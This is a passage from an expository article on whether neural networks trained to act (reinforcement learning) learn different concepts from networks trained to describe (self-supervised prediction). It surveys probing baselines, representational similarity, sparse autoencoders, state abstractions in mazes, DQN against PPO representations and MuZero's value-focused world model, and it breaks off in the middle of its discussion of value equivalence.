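# Why concepts learned for acting may differ from concepts learned for describing

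## Acting, describing and how concepts are read from a network

A neural network turns each input into a pattern of internal activity, called its representation of that input. When these patterns consistently separate one kind of input from another, such as pictures with a dog from pictures without, the representation draws a distinction. Here, "concept" means a distinction of this kind. Training strongly influences which concepts a network learns. Some networks learn by choosing actions and getting rewards for the results, while others learn by predicting or reconstructing data. The question is whether these two kinds of training lead to different concepts, and whether one leads more readily to the concepts that people have.

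Suppose a taxi is coming down a wet street at dusk. One person at the kerb wants a ride, and another has to write a caption for a photograph of the scene. The person who wants a ride has to tell whether the taxi is free, which in many cities is shown by a small lamp on the roof, and whether the driver can still pull over. The shop awnings and the terrier by the lamp post don't affect what that person should do. The caption writer needs the terrier and the rain but hardly needs the roof lamp, because "a taxi on a wet street" is accurate whether or not the taxi is free. *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Echchahed and Castro, 2025) gives a similar example of a self-driving car, which may be able to detect the colour of the buildings but steers by the other vehicles, the lights, the signs and the pedestrians.

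A system trained to act will not necessarily have poorer concepts than one trained to describe. That conclusion would require assuming that training removes whatever the task does not require and that there is only ever one thing to do on the street, and neither assumption is safe.

### Three kinds of training

Reinforcement learning, the main way to train a system to act, has its own words for the situation at the kerb. The *state* is the situation as it stands: where the taxi is, whether its lamp is on. An *action* is something the person can do about it, such as raising an arm or walking to the corner. The *reward* is a number that scores how things go, and the *policy* is the rule that picks an action in each state. Rewards often come late, so it helps to estimate how much is still to come. Write $r_t$ for the reward at time $t$, and $\gamma$ for a discount factor between 0 and 1 that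 makes distant rewards count for less. The return from time $t$ is then

$$G_t = \sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k r_{t+k},$$

and the *value function* $V^\pi(s) = \mathbb{E}[G_t \mid s_t = s]$ is the return to expect from state $s$ under policy $\pi$. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy so that the system's own actions bring in more reward.

In self-supervised learning, the main way to train a system to describe, the system predicts some parts of its data (the next frame of a video, a hidden patch of a photograph, the next word of a text) from other parts. The right answers come from the data, and there is no reward.

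Imitation learning borrows from both. The system predicts which action a person or another program took in a recorded situation. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, writes the usual version, behaviour cloning, as

$$\max_\theta \sum \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid h_t, g),$$

where $h_t$ is the history of observations and actions up to time $t$, $g$ is the task and $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable weights. Reward appears nowhere in the formula. A clone of a bad driver scores well by driving badly in the same way, and Zhu notes that the method has no explicit mechanism for improving on the demonstrations.

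Two axes sort the three kinds of training: what the system outputs, and what corrects it.

| Training | What the system outputs | What corrects it |
|---|---|---|
| Self-supervised learning | observations (frames, patches, words) | recorded data |
| Imitation learning | actions | recorded data |
| Reinforcement learning | actions | reward |

Imitation therefore falls between the other two, which matters for several later cases. A chess network that learns from recorded games outputs moves, as a self-play network does, but it is corrected against the moves people played. If the two networks learn similar concepts, the output is probably what matters. If their concepts differ, the reward may explain the difference. Some systems don't fit the table neatly. MuZero, a game-playing program, learns to predict, but only the quantities it needs for planning. For a language model, a word is an observation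 while the model learns from other people's text, and an action once the model is also trained on reward for its answers.

### Probes and their baselines

Suppose someone wants to know whether a driving network separates free taxis from occupied ones. They freeze the network's weights, run a few thousand labelled street scenes through it, and save the activity at one layer as a vector $h$ for each scene. They then fit a linear probe on most of the scenes and measure its accuracy on the rest. The probe is a linear classifier, $\mathrm{softmax}(Wh + b)$, which can do little more than compute weighted sums of the entries of $h$.

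A probe's accuracy means little by itself. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, asks whether a score of 87.8 is high or low. If 85% of the taxis are occupied, a probe that always predicts "occupied" scores 85. A probe on the raw pixels might do as well as one on the network's activity, and then the network has not made the concept any easier to read. A network with random weights has learned nothing but still passes along much of its input, so a probe on it may also score well.

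Probes can read a surprising amount from an untrained network. Othello-GPT is a small language model trained to continue lists of moves in the board game Othello with legal moves, without being given a picture of the board. Researchers trained probes with one hidden layer to read off whether each square was black, white or empty. According to *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025), these probes misread 1.7% of squares from the trained network and 26.2% from a randomly initialised one. They therefore got nearly 74% of squares right from a network that had learned nothing, and without this baseline, researchers could have mistaken a similar score for evidence that a trained network had learned to represent the board.

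A flexible probe can also learn the task itself instead of reading the answer from the network. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests for this using parts of speech in ELMo, an early language model. It gives each word in the vocabulary a random label, so a probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which label. Selectivity is the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus its accuracy on the random ones. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real labels and 71.2% on the random ones. A probe with a hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its extra capacity went almost entirely to memorisation. Selectivity and accuracy can also rank layers differently: ELMo's first layer had higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4). The ranking of two networks with different training could likewise depend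 on the measure. Random labels work only where the same items appear in both training and test data, as words do. Whole chess positions and camera images seldom repeat, so for those, comparisons with the untrained network and the raw input matter more.

### Comparing whole representations

A probe needs a concept with a name and a set of labels. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) needs neither. It compares two networks by which pairs of inputs produce similar activity in each. Take three scenes: A has a free taxi in the rain, B an occupied taxi in the rain, and C a free taxi in sunshine. Some invented similarities for a captioning network and a hailing network:

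| Pair | Captioning network | Hailing network |
|---|---|---|
| A and B (both in rain) | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| A and C (both free) | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| B and C | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The RSA score is the correlation between the two columns, here about −0.27. A second captioning network with similarities of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 would correlate with the first at 0.99. Three inputs are too few for real use; a hundred give 4,950 pairs. One of the columns can also come from people's ratings of how alike the scenes seem.

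A low RSA score between an acting network and a describing one does not establish that their concepts differ. Networks seem to represent more features than they have units by giving each feature a direction in the space of activity and letting the directions overlap, which researchers call superposition. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations in Superposition* (Liu, Issa and colleagues, 2026) proved that RSA scores then depend on how the features are packed into the units as well as on which features are present. If two networks hold the same $n$ features in $m$ units, with $m$ much smaller than $n$ and with unrelated random packings, their expected score is about $m/n$. A thousand shared features in a hundred units would give roughly 0.1. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared only some of their features could score higher than pairs that shared all of them, if the pairs that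 shared all of them had packed them more tightly. Networks of similar design probably have related packings, which would reduce the effect.

### Unpacking features

Sparse autoencoders try to undo the packing. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), an early paper on the method, starts from the observation that a single unit often responds to several unrelated things. The autoencoder is a second, simpler network that learns to rebuild the first network's activity $x$ from a long list of directions $d_j$, using only a few at a time:

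$$x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j, \qquad \text{loss} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_j |z_j|.$$

Here $\hat{x}$ is the rebuilt activity, and the second term of the loss penalizes every nonzero $z_j$. A researcher then looks at the inputs that activate a given direction, called a sparse feature, and names the feature if those inputs have something in common. The main advantage over probes is that nobody has to decide beforehand which concepts to look for.

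The names given to features may be unreliable. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) made artificial activity from 3,200 known features, some far more frequent than others, and trained four types of autoencoder on it. All four explained 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features, nearly all of them among the most frequent. On real language models, autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values scored 0.87 for how interpretable their features were, close to the 0.90 of fully trained ones. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports a similar problem when the language model itself has random weights. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (2025) reports that two autoencoders learn partly different features from the same data,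 so a concept missing from one list may well appear in another.

*Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder, which can compare two networks feature by feature. It learns a single list of features for both networks and gives each feature a separate direction in each network. A feature counts as exclusive to one network if its direction in the other has nearly zero length. In a comparison of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet with its base model, four to five thousand of the crosscoder's million features were exclusive to each model.

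Some of that exclusivity can be an artefact. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, traced the problem to the sparsity penalty, which increases with the length of each direction. When a concept is present but weaker in the base model, training may shrink its direction there to zero to reduce the penalty. The crosscoder may also reconstruct the base model's version from other features. In a small Gemma model, at least one of these problems affected most of the 3,176 features that looked exclusive to the chat version. Most of these errors disappeared when the crosscoder instead kept only the strongest activations in each batch, with no penalty on length. This matters for any claim that reinforcement learning gave a language model new concepts.

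### Decodable and used

A probe can show that a network's activity contains information about a concept, but not that the rest of the network uses that information. To find out whether it does, researchers intervene by changing the activity in the middle of a computation and observing the output.

One way to test whether a network uses a concept is to remove it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) did this in *Amnesic Probing* with BERT, a language model that predicts words from context. They trained a linear probe to detect the concept, deleted the directions it relied on, and repeated this on what remained until no probe could beat always guessing the most common answer. Deleting fine-grained parts of speech cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 12.3%. Deleting the same number of random directions cut it to 56.5%, so general damage explains much of the drop but not all of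 it. A probe could also find the beginnings of phrases with 85% accuracy, against 59% for always giving the most common answer, but deleting that information barely changed word prediction accuracy (94.0% before, 94.2% after). BERT may have finished using it at an earlier layer.

Another way is activation patching, which copies a network's activity on one input into its run on another. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) applied this to a network that counts shapes in an image. The network keeps a vector for each patch of the image and a summary vector that it uses to produce the final count. In the middle layers, a probe could read the count from the summary vector over 90% of the time, but swapping in the summary vector from an image with a different count did not change the network's answer. Probes could read little about the total count from the vectors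 for individual shapes, yet moving one of these from a two-shape image into a one-shape image changed the answer from 1 to 2.

A probe can weight the wrong features even when the network does use the concept. Tiwari, Davis and Sinha (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, studied a truthfulness probe on a Gemma model and found only about 12% overlap between the features the probe weighted and those that drove the model's output. Removing features in the overlap flipped up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that only the probe relied on.

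When a network carries information it doesn't use, the reason is often that nothing in training removed it. Belinkov reviews an experiment in which Ravichander and colleagues arranged the training data so that a property could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property. Similarly, training a driving network by reward does not favour keeping the colour of the awnings on the street, but it does not strongly favour erasing it either. We would therefore learn very little about how the network drives from finding awning colour in its activity.

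Failure to decode a concept is also unreliable evidence about what a network represents. The original study of Othello-GPT, *Emergent World Representations* (2022), got poor results from linear probes and concluded that the network encoded the board non-linearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, kept the linear probes but changed the labels. Accuracy had levelled off at about 75% with the labels black, white and empty, but it reached 99.6% with mine, yours and empty, defined relative to the player about to move. The network did encode the board linearly, in terms of whose pieces they were rather than their colour. Adding the "mine" or "yours" direction to the network's activity also changed its predicted moves to fit the altered board. Judged against that board, the average number of wrong moves per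 position fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.1 with it.

A spectator would describe the board in terms of black and white. Othello-GPT outputs only moves, and legal moves follow most directly from labelling the discs "mine" and "yours". It was trained without any reward, so in this case the output alone seems to have been enough to give a concept the player's point of view.

### When a concept counts as human-aligned

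People have names for a free taxi, an attacked queen or a dead end. Researchers use three sorts of test to support the claim that a network has such a concept too, and the cases ahead use all three. They can decode the concept from the network's activity, with accuracy clearly above the baselines. They can change the activity and check that behaviour shifts as the concept would predict. Or they can compare the network with human judgements, for instance by using RSA with people's similarity ratings. Passing one test does not guarantee passing another. BERT's phrase boundaries pass the decoding test but fail the behavioural one, at least at the layer that Elazar and colleagues examined, and a network might organise scenes much as people do without having any single direction that corresponds to a word. All three tests also start from concepts that people already have, so a useful distinction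 without a human name would fail them or never be tested.

Even when researchers find a difference, its cause may be unclear. Belinkov points out that they tend to compare models trained on different datasets, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the model from the effect of the data. Reinforcement learning makes this worse because the system collects its own data, and it visits different states as its policy improves. Architecture also matters, since a narrower network has to pack its features more tightly, and that alone can lower an RSA score. So does the format of the input. A program that gets a chessboard as a grid starts much closer to "this piece is attacked" than one that gets a list of moves. Finally, a network may have a concept because it plays well, in which case a weaker network with the same kind of training would lack it.

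The number of goals may be the easiest confound to forget. Zhu defines the aim of a generalist agent as high reward averaged over many tasks and environments, whereas classical reinforcement learning often fixes one task and one environment. Someone who only hails taxis can ignore the terrier and the awnings, but someone who must also find the shop with the green awning or return a lost dog needs much of what the caption writer needs, and learns it by acting.

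## A maze: which states value learners and policy learners merge

Someone hailing a taxi can ignore the awnings because two streets that differ only in their awnings call for the same gesture and lead to the same ride. These are separate reasons to treat the streets as alike, and one can hold without the other. Reinforcement learning has several precise definitions of when two states are alike, and they differ in which squares of a maze they merge.

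All of them start from a Markov decision process (MDP), which has states, actions, a reward $r(s,a)$ for taking action $a$ in state $s$, and a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ that the action leads to state $s'$.

### Four squares and a goal

The maze is a two-by-two grid. The agent starts at the bottom left and can move up, down, left or right, and a move into a wall leaves it where it was. Reaching the top-right square earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. All other moves earn 0.

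The strictest version is *bisimulation*. Two states $s$ and $t$ are bisimilar if, for every action $a$ and every group $C$ of bisimilar states,

$$r(s,a) = r(t,a) \quad\text{and}\quad \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid s,a) = \sum_{s' \in C} P(s' \mid t,a).$$

Bisimulation merges no states on this grid. The top-left and bottom-right squares are both one step from the goal, but moving right earns 1 from the top-left square and 0 from the bottom-right one, where a wall blocks the move. The start differs from both because no single move from it earns anything. Bisimulation does remove details that affect neither rewards nor movement. If a lamp beside the grid blinked at random, there would be eight states (four squares, each with the lamp on or off), and bisimulation would merge them into four.

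An *MDP homomorphism* also lets the actions change names. Ravindran (2004), in *An Algebraic Approach to Abstraction in Reinforcement Learning*, built a general framework for abstraction on this idea. A symmetry of the problem is a pair of maps, $g_S$ on states and $g_A$ on actions, with

$$P(g_S s' \mid g_S s, g_A a) = P(s' \mid s,a) \quad\text{and}\quad r(g_S s, g_A a) = r(s,a).$$

Reflecting the grid across the diagonal from the start to the goal swaps the two side squares, swaps up with right and down with left, and leaves every transition and reward unchanged. The side squares can therefore be treated as one state, "beside the goal", with one winning move, "step onto the goal". A learner that estimates a value for each of the four moves from the three non-goal squares must estimate twelve values, and using the symmetry reduces that to six.

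*Policy equivalence* requires only that two states have the same best action. This separates the side squares again, because the agent should go right from one and up from the other. At the start square, both moves are equally good. If the agent settles on going right, the start square merges with the top-left square, although the start square is twice as far from the goal.

A learner that has to reconstruct a picture of the grid must distinguish all four squares, because the picture shows the agent in a different place for each one. It must also keep track of the lamp.

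| What two states must share | Groups on the grid (without the lamp) |
|---|---|
| The picture | start; top left; bottom right; goal |
| Rewards and next states for every action (bisimulation) | start; top left; bottom right; goal |
| The same, after renaming actions (homomorphism) | start; top left with bottom right; goal |
| The value | start; top left with bottom right; goal |
| The best action | start with top left; bottom right (the goal needs no action) |

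*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) describes five levels of such groupings. The finest preserves the whole one-step model, as bisimulation does, and the coarsest preserves only the best action. In between are abstractions that preserve action values. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the expected return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and then following a given policy, here the best one.

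*Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs*, by Walsh, Li and Littman, describes a small grid world whose state consists of a horizontal position, a vertical position, a colour and a counter. The agent can move, raise the counter for a fixed penalty, or change the colour for a penalty that depends on the current colour. Preserving every optimal action value requires both coordinates and the colour. Preserving the best action and its value requires only the coordinates, and preserving the best action alone requires only the horizontal position. A learner that had to reproduce the state would need all four variables.

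The coarsest grouping, which merges states only by best action, can give a bad policy to an agent that plans with values or learns action values. A merged state may include squares both near the goal and far from it, so its value is wrong for most of them, and the agent then makes bad choices elsewhere. Walsh and colleagues note that methods which search for a policy directly may still work. This is a theoretical reason for value learners and policy learners to keep different distinctions between states, even when they end up behaving alike.

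### Two learners in one labyrinth

Halvagal, Lee and Chung (2026), in *Task-Induced Representational Invariances Depend on Learning Objective in Deep RL*, looked for that difference in two standard algorithms. DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the action value of every move and picks the move with the highest estimate. PPO (proximal policy optimisation) outputs a probability for each move and raises the probability of moves that turn out better than expected. The expectation comes from the critic, a second output of PPO's network that estimates the value of the state.

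The maze copies a labyrinth from a study of mice and has six forks on the way to the goal. Both networks took an overhead image of it as input and had the same two convolutional layers followed by two fully connected layers. They differed only in their outputs, and both learned to solve the maze.

In this maze, the homomorphism mostly merges states that follow a wrong turn. After such a turn, the two corridors at the next fork are mirror images and equally useless, so swapping the names of the moves makes them the same. States with the same best action, by contrast, can be anywhere in the maze.

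Halvagal and colleagues ran every state through each trained network and measured how similar the network's activity was for each pair of states. They averaged these similarities over homomorphic pairs, over pairs with the same best action, and over all pairs. This is representational similarity analysis, except that it compares the network with groupings of states instead of with a second network. In DQN, activity was much more similar than average for homomorphic pairs but not for same-action pairs. In PPO it was the other way round. Both patterns appeared during training before performance peaked.

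Homomorphic pairs and same-action pairs overlap, which could confuse the comparison. Of all pairs of states, 2.4% were homomorphic and 30% shared the best action. Among the homomorphic pairs, 62% also shared the best action, but only 5% of the same-action pairs were homomorphic. These few homomorphic pairs therefore can't explain PPO's similarity for same-action pairs.

Homomorphic pairs stayed near the average similarity in PPO's activity, even though 62% of them share a best action, compared with 30% of pairs overall. If PPO sorted states purely by best action, these pairs should be somewhat more similar than average. Something else in its activity must be keeping them apart, perhaps just how the states look.

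DQN and PPO also collect their data differently. DQN stores old experience and learns from it repeatedly, whereas PPO learns only from what its current policy has just done. To separate the effect of the data from that of the objective, Halvagal and colleagues trained a third algorithm, deep SARSA, which learns action values as DQN does but from fresh experience as PPO does. On a smaller labyrinth with four levels, the homomorphism appeared in the activity of SARSA and DQN but not PPO. This is good evidence that the objective matters more than how the data is collected. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, though, because SARSA needed an extra reward based on distance to the goal to learn, and distance also determines value in a maze.

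### Value or symmetry?

DQN may represent homomorphic states alike because it sorts states by value, without discovering the symmetry of the maze. Homomorphic states always have the same optimal value, and Halvagal and colleagues acknowledge that grouping by value and grouping by symmetry coincide in this labyrinth. They also found that DQN's value estimates were more accurate than those of PPO's critic, which fits the simpler explanation that DQN groups states by value.

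A different maze could distinguish a network that encodes value from one that encodes symmetry. Suppose one square is three steps from the goal along a bare corridor, and another is three steps away but beside a dead end. The squares have the same value, but no renaming of moves makes them equivalent, because one has an exit that the other lacks. The network's activity at the two squares would be similar if it encodes value, but not if it encodes symmetry.

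Whichever it encodes, DQN can't have merged the symmetric states completely, because its activity must still distinguish the moves they require. On the small grid, a network with identical activity for the two side squares would choose the same move in both, and in one of them that move would hit the wall.

The remainder might be small because values differ far more between distant squares than between moves at one square. With a discount factor of 0.99, a square ten moves from the goal has a value of $0.99^9 \approx 0.914$. Stepping the wrong way and coming back adds two moves, so that action has a value of $0.99^{11} \approx 0.895$. A square sixty moves away has a value of only $0.99^{59} \approx 0.553$. A network trained to predict all these numbers accurately would therefore benefit from using most of its activity to represent value. The best action could still be easy to read with a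 linear probe, even though it contributes little to the similarity scores.

Halvagal and colleagues also suggest testing whether a single linear map turns the activity for each state into the activity for its mirror image. If it does, the network represents how the moves change names instead of discarding the difference.

### Beyond the labyrinth

The contrast was weaker in Cartpole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in the video game Pong. Neither has a known exact reduction, so Halvagal and colleagues compared states with their mirror images. In Cartpole, both DQN and PPO had similar activity for states in which they chose the same action, but only DQN had more similar activity for mirror images than for random pairs. In Pong, DQN's activity was slightly more similar for mirror images than for random pairs. PPO grouped Pong states by action, but mostly in its last layers.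 Mirror images also have equal values, so these results don't distinguish between DQN encoding symmetry and encoding value.

They also tested whether the difference matters for learning a new task. They trained networks on one of three Atari games (Breakout, Space Invaders and Pong), replaced the output layer and trained them on another. Earlier training raised DQN's final score in four of the six ordered pairs of games, left it unchanged in one and halved it in the other. PPO did better in one pair and slightly or considerably worse in the other five. Each condition had three runs, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between runs.

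Halvagal and colleagues connect DQN's advantage to symmetry. DQN transferred best from Space Invaders to Breakout, which are both symmetric about a vertical axis, and clearly failed only from Space Invaders to Pong, whose axis is horizontal. But DQN's score rose from 11.8 to 12.7 when it transferred from Breakout to Pong, which involves the same change of axis. Halvagal and colleagues say that the transfer evidence is a correlation, and DQN and PPO differ in many ways besides which states they merge. One could test for causation by training PPO with an added objective that makes it encode the symmetry, then checking whether transfer improves.

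The last experiment tested a language model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, on navigating a 15-node labyrinth from a text description. States with the same best move had similar activity in all six description formats. Homomorphic states had more similar activity than states at the same depth only when the prompt drew the maze as a tree in text characters and, to a lesser extent, when it listed the connections in order. A shuffled list of connections contained the same information but did not produce this pattern. The model's weights were the same in every case, so the input format alone changed which states had similar activity.

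### Enough for value, too little for action

In the maze, the value learner had to tell moves apart because it estimated a value for each one. A network that estimates only the value of a state doesn't need to make that distinction. *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (Hyeon, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when a system has to act on what such a network has learned.

Their systems have two levels. A planner chooses a nearby subgoal and passes a compressed code for it to a controller, which chooses the movements. A common design learns the code by training a network to estimate values, but this can fail. If an agent is at 5 on a number line and the goal is either 4 or 6, both goals are one step away, so they have the same value. A code that records only the distance allows perfect value estimates but omits the direction, which the controller needs to choose a movement.

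Write $S$ for the state, $G$ for the goal, $A$ for the best action, $V$ for the value and $Z$ for the code. The conditional mutual information $I(A;G \mid S,Z)$ measures how much the goal would still reveal about the best action to someone who already had the state and the code. If it is zero, the code is *action-sufficient*. If $I(V;G \mid S,Z)$ is zero, it is *value-sufficient*. Hyeon and colleagues proved that for any value-sufficient code

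$$I(A;G \mid S,Z) = I(A;G \mid S,V) - I(A;Z \mid S,V).$$

The first term on the right is the uncertainty about the action that remains once the value is known, and the second is how much of that uncertainty the code removes. On the number line, the value doesn't determine the direction, and a code that records only distance removes none of the uncertainty.

A test of this used a small grid with two cubes to carry, where every quantity could be computed exactly. Success depended much more on action sufficiency than on value sufficiency. A code with only the direction to the goal tended to work, even though it could not support accurate values. Codes that preserved the value but lost the direction did much worse.

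The comparison on a larger benchmark of manipulation tasks bears directly on acting and describing. Hyeon and colleagues compared four ways of passing on the subgoal, here with the benchmark's "play" data:

| How the controller receives the subgoal | Success with two cubes | Success with three cubes |
|---|---|---|
| Code learned by estimating values | 26% | 16% |
| Raw subgoal, no code | 27% | 23% |
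| Code learned by reconstructing the goal | 35% | 24% |
| Code learned with the controller, by predicting actions | 42% | 41% |

The code trained to describe the goal was more useful for acting than the one trained on value, but less useful than the one trained on actions. Hyeon and colleagues attribute the second difference to irrelevant detail in the goal code, which makes it harder for the planner to predict. The action code's training was also close to imitation learning, since it consisted of predicting recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to better outcomes.

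Estimating value and choosing actions also call for different representations within a single PPO agent. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (Garcin, McInroe et al., 2025) gives the example of an agent that accepts or rejects parts on an assembly line, where accepting a defective part ends the episode. The smallest adequate representation for the actor, which chooses the actions, has two states, "accept" and "reject". For the critic, which estimates value, it has one state for each possible value, and the value depends on how many parts are left. An agent with only the critic's representation could not tell whether a part was defective, so its best policy would be to reject every part.

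They then trained PPO on Procgen, a set of 16 games with many generated levels, using either a shared network or separate networks for the actor and critic. Compared with the shared network, the separate critic's activity carried 35% more information about which level the agent was in, and the separate actor's carried 20% less. A measure of how well the activity distinguished consecutive moments of play from unrelated ones rose by 324% in the critic and fell by 96% in the actor. In this respect, the critic is more like a network trained to predict what comes next than like the actor trained alongside it.

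One result shows how the data an agent collects can obscure the effect of what each network is trained to do. Separating the networks raised information about value by 37% in the actor too, although the actor wasn't trained to estimate value. Garcin and colleagues traced this to the critic's influence on PPO's updates, which led the agent to visit situations that carried more information about value. The actor extracted about the same share of the available information.

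Knowing that a network learned for acting is therefore not enough to predict which concepts it will have. A concept that matters for value, such as how many parts are left, may be represented strongly in a critic or a DQN but weakly in an actor, even though all three were trained on reward. The result of comparing a network trained on reward with one trained on prediction could therefore depend on which part of the reward-trained network a researcher probes.

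### How much detail reward pays for

So far two states have either counted as the same or not. Rate-distortion theory, which studies how much error a given amount of compression must cause, allows degrees. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, compresses states and actions into abstract versions $\bar S$ and $\bar A$ by minimising

$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\, \bar\Delta.$$

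The first two terms measure how much detail the abstraction keeps about states and actions. $\bar\Delta$ measures how much state-action pairs differ from their stand-ins in the abstraction, both in their rewards and in what happens next. A small $\beta$ favours a coarse abstraction, and raising it adds detail. Rosas proved that the error in the final values is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of two errors, one from not having solved the abstract problem and one from the abstraction itself. His method therefore starts coarse and adds detail once the first error has fallen to about the size of the second.

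He tested it on three small standard problems: moving between four rooms, driving a taxi to collect and drop off passengers, and fetching a key to open a door. The table gives the effective number of state-action pairs each abstraction kept, as a fraction of the original number.

| Problem | Bisimulation | Homomorphism | Rosas, at optimal performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
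| Taxi | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| Door and key | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.13 |

Bisimulation merged no states, as on the two-by-two grid. The softer abstraction kept much less detail than either exact abstraction because it could get some values wrong as long as it preserved the best policy. *Remember the Decision, Not the Description* (2026) applies similar reasoning to the memory of language-model agents. It compresses their past interactions and measures how much worse their decisions become.

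Compression preserves some features that people would recognise. In another of Rosas's tests, an agent looks after a ring of computers that fail more often when their neighbours are down, and it can restart one at a time. The compressed states carried about one bit of information about how many machines had failed and slightly more about the pattern of failures among neighbours. A human technician would probably track both. But Rosas chose which features to check, and an optimiser with full knowledge of the problem produced the abstraction. The result therefore concerns the information needed to earn the reward, and a neural network trained on the same reward may keep a good deal more.

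The amount of information can also be a poor guide to its usefulness. *When Does Less Information Pay?* (Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues, 2026) enumerates all 15 ways of grouping four equally likely states, labelled 00, 01, 10 and 11. Suppose the task is to report the left digit. Grouping 00 with 01 and 10 with 11 keeps one bit and allows a perfect score. Grouping only 00 with 10 keeps 1.5 bits on average but allows at most 75% accuracy. If the agent has to report the left digit on some occasions and the right digit on others, only the grouping that keeps all four states apart allows a perfect score on both, so the agent needs all the information in a full description of its world.

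## MuZero: a world model trained only for planning

An agent that plans has to predict the results of its actions, and it can try to predict everything or only what its choices depend on. A chess program can work out the result of a move from the rules, but a program that plays a video game from the screen isn't given the rules. To plan, it has to learn a model of the game. Most earlier models learned to predict either the true state of the environment or future images. MuZero learns to predict only rewards, values and its own choice of moves.

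*Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) presented MuZero as the successor to AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned board games by playing against itself but had to be given the rules of a game to look ahead in it.

### Planning without a picture

MuZero has three connected networks. The first, $h$, turns recent observations into a vector called the hidden state. The second, $g$, takes a hidden state and a possible action, and produces a reward and the next hidden state. The third, $f$, produces a policy and a value from a hidden state:

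$$s^0 = h(o_1,\dots,o_t), \qquad (r^k, s^k) = g(s^{k-1}, a^k), \qquad (p^k, v^k) = f(s^k).$$

In the video game Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. To estimate how good two steps to the left would be, MuZero applies $g$ twice, adds up the predicted rewards and uses $f$ to estimate the value of what follows, without ever producing an image of the paddle.

MuZero chooses its moves by Monte Carlo tree search. The search tries many action sequences in the model, concentrating on those that the policy favours or that have turned out well so far. MuZero then tends to choose the action that the search tried most often. It ran 800 simulations per move in board games and 50 in Atari games.

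To train the networks, MuZero takes a stretch of recorded play, runs the model for $K = 5$ steps with the recorded actions, and adjusts all three networks together to reduce

$$\sum_{k=0}^{K} \Big[\, l^r(u_{t+k}, r^k) + l^v(z_{t+k}, v^k) + l^p(\pi_{t+k}, p^k) \Big] + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term compares the predicted reward with the reward $u$ that MuZero received. The second compares the predicted value with $z$, which is the final result in a board game and an estimate of the return in Atari. The third compares the predicted policy with $\pi$, the distribution of moves from the search, and the last term keeps the weights small. No term compares the hidden state with the board or the screen. MuZero can therefore discard the colour of the bricks without increasing the loss, although nothing in the loss makes it do so.

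Zhu uses the term observation-space world model for a model that predicts future images or sensor readings. Its training error counts every pixel, whether or not that pixel affects the score. By contrast, *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) classes MuZero as a planning-oriented latent world model, where "latent" means that it predicts hidden states. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that a model can be good for making decisions even if it reconstructs pixels badly, and that a visually accurate model can be poor for control if it misses something that affects reward.

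MuZero matched AlphaZero at chess and shogi and slightly exceeded it at Go, without knowing the rules. Across 57 Atari games, its median score was 2,041% of a human tester's, compared with 1,921% for R2D2, the best earlier agent, which learned no model. MuZero also beat SimPLe, the best earlier agent with a model, in every game. Unlike MuZero's model, SimPLe's predicts images, but the two programs differ in too many other ways for their scores to be a fair test of the two kinds of model.

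### Wrong about the world, right about value

Suppose an agent in a house pulls a lever. In the real house, the lever drops the agent into the cellar half the time and lifts it to the attic the other half. In the agent's model, the lever always leads to the hall.

| | Cellar | Attic | Hall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability in the real house | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Probability in the model | 0 | 0 | 1 |
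| First function, $v_1$ | 0 | 10 | 5 |
| Second function, $v_2$ | 0 | 4 | 8 |

If $v_1$ gives the value of each room, pulling the lever earns no immediate reward and the discount factor is 0.9, then pulling the lever is worth $0.9 \times (0.5 \times 0 + 0.5 \times 10) = 4.5$ in the real house and $0.9 \times 5 = 4.5$ in the model. Planning with $v_1$ would never reveal that the model is wrong every time about where the agent will end up.

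Grimm, Barreto and colleagues (2020), in *The Value Equivalence Principle for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, made this idea precise. The calculation above is one step of the *Bellman operator*, which takes a policy $\pi$ and a function $v$ on states and returns the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

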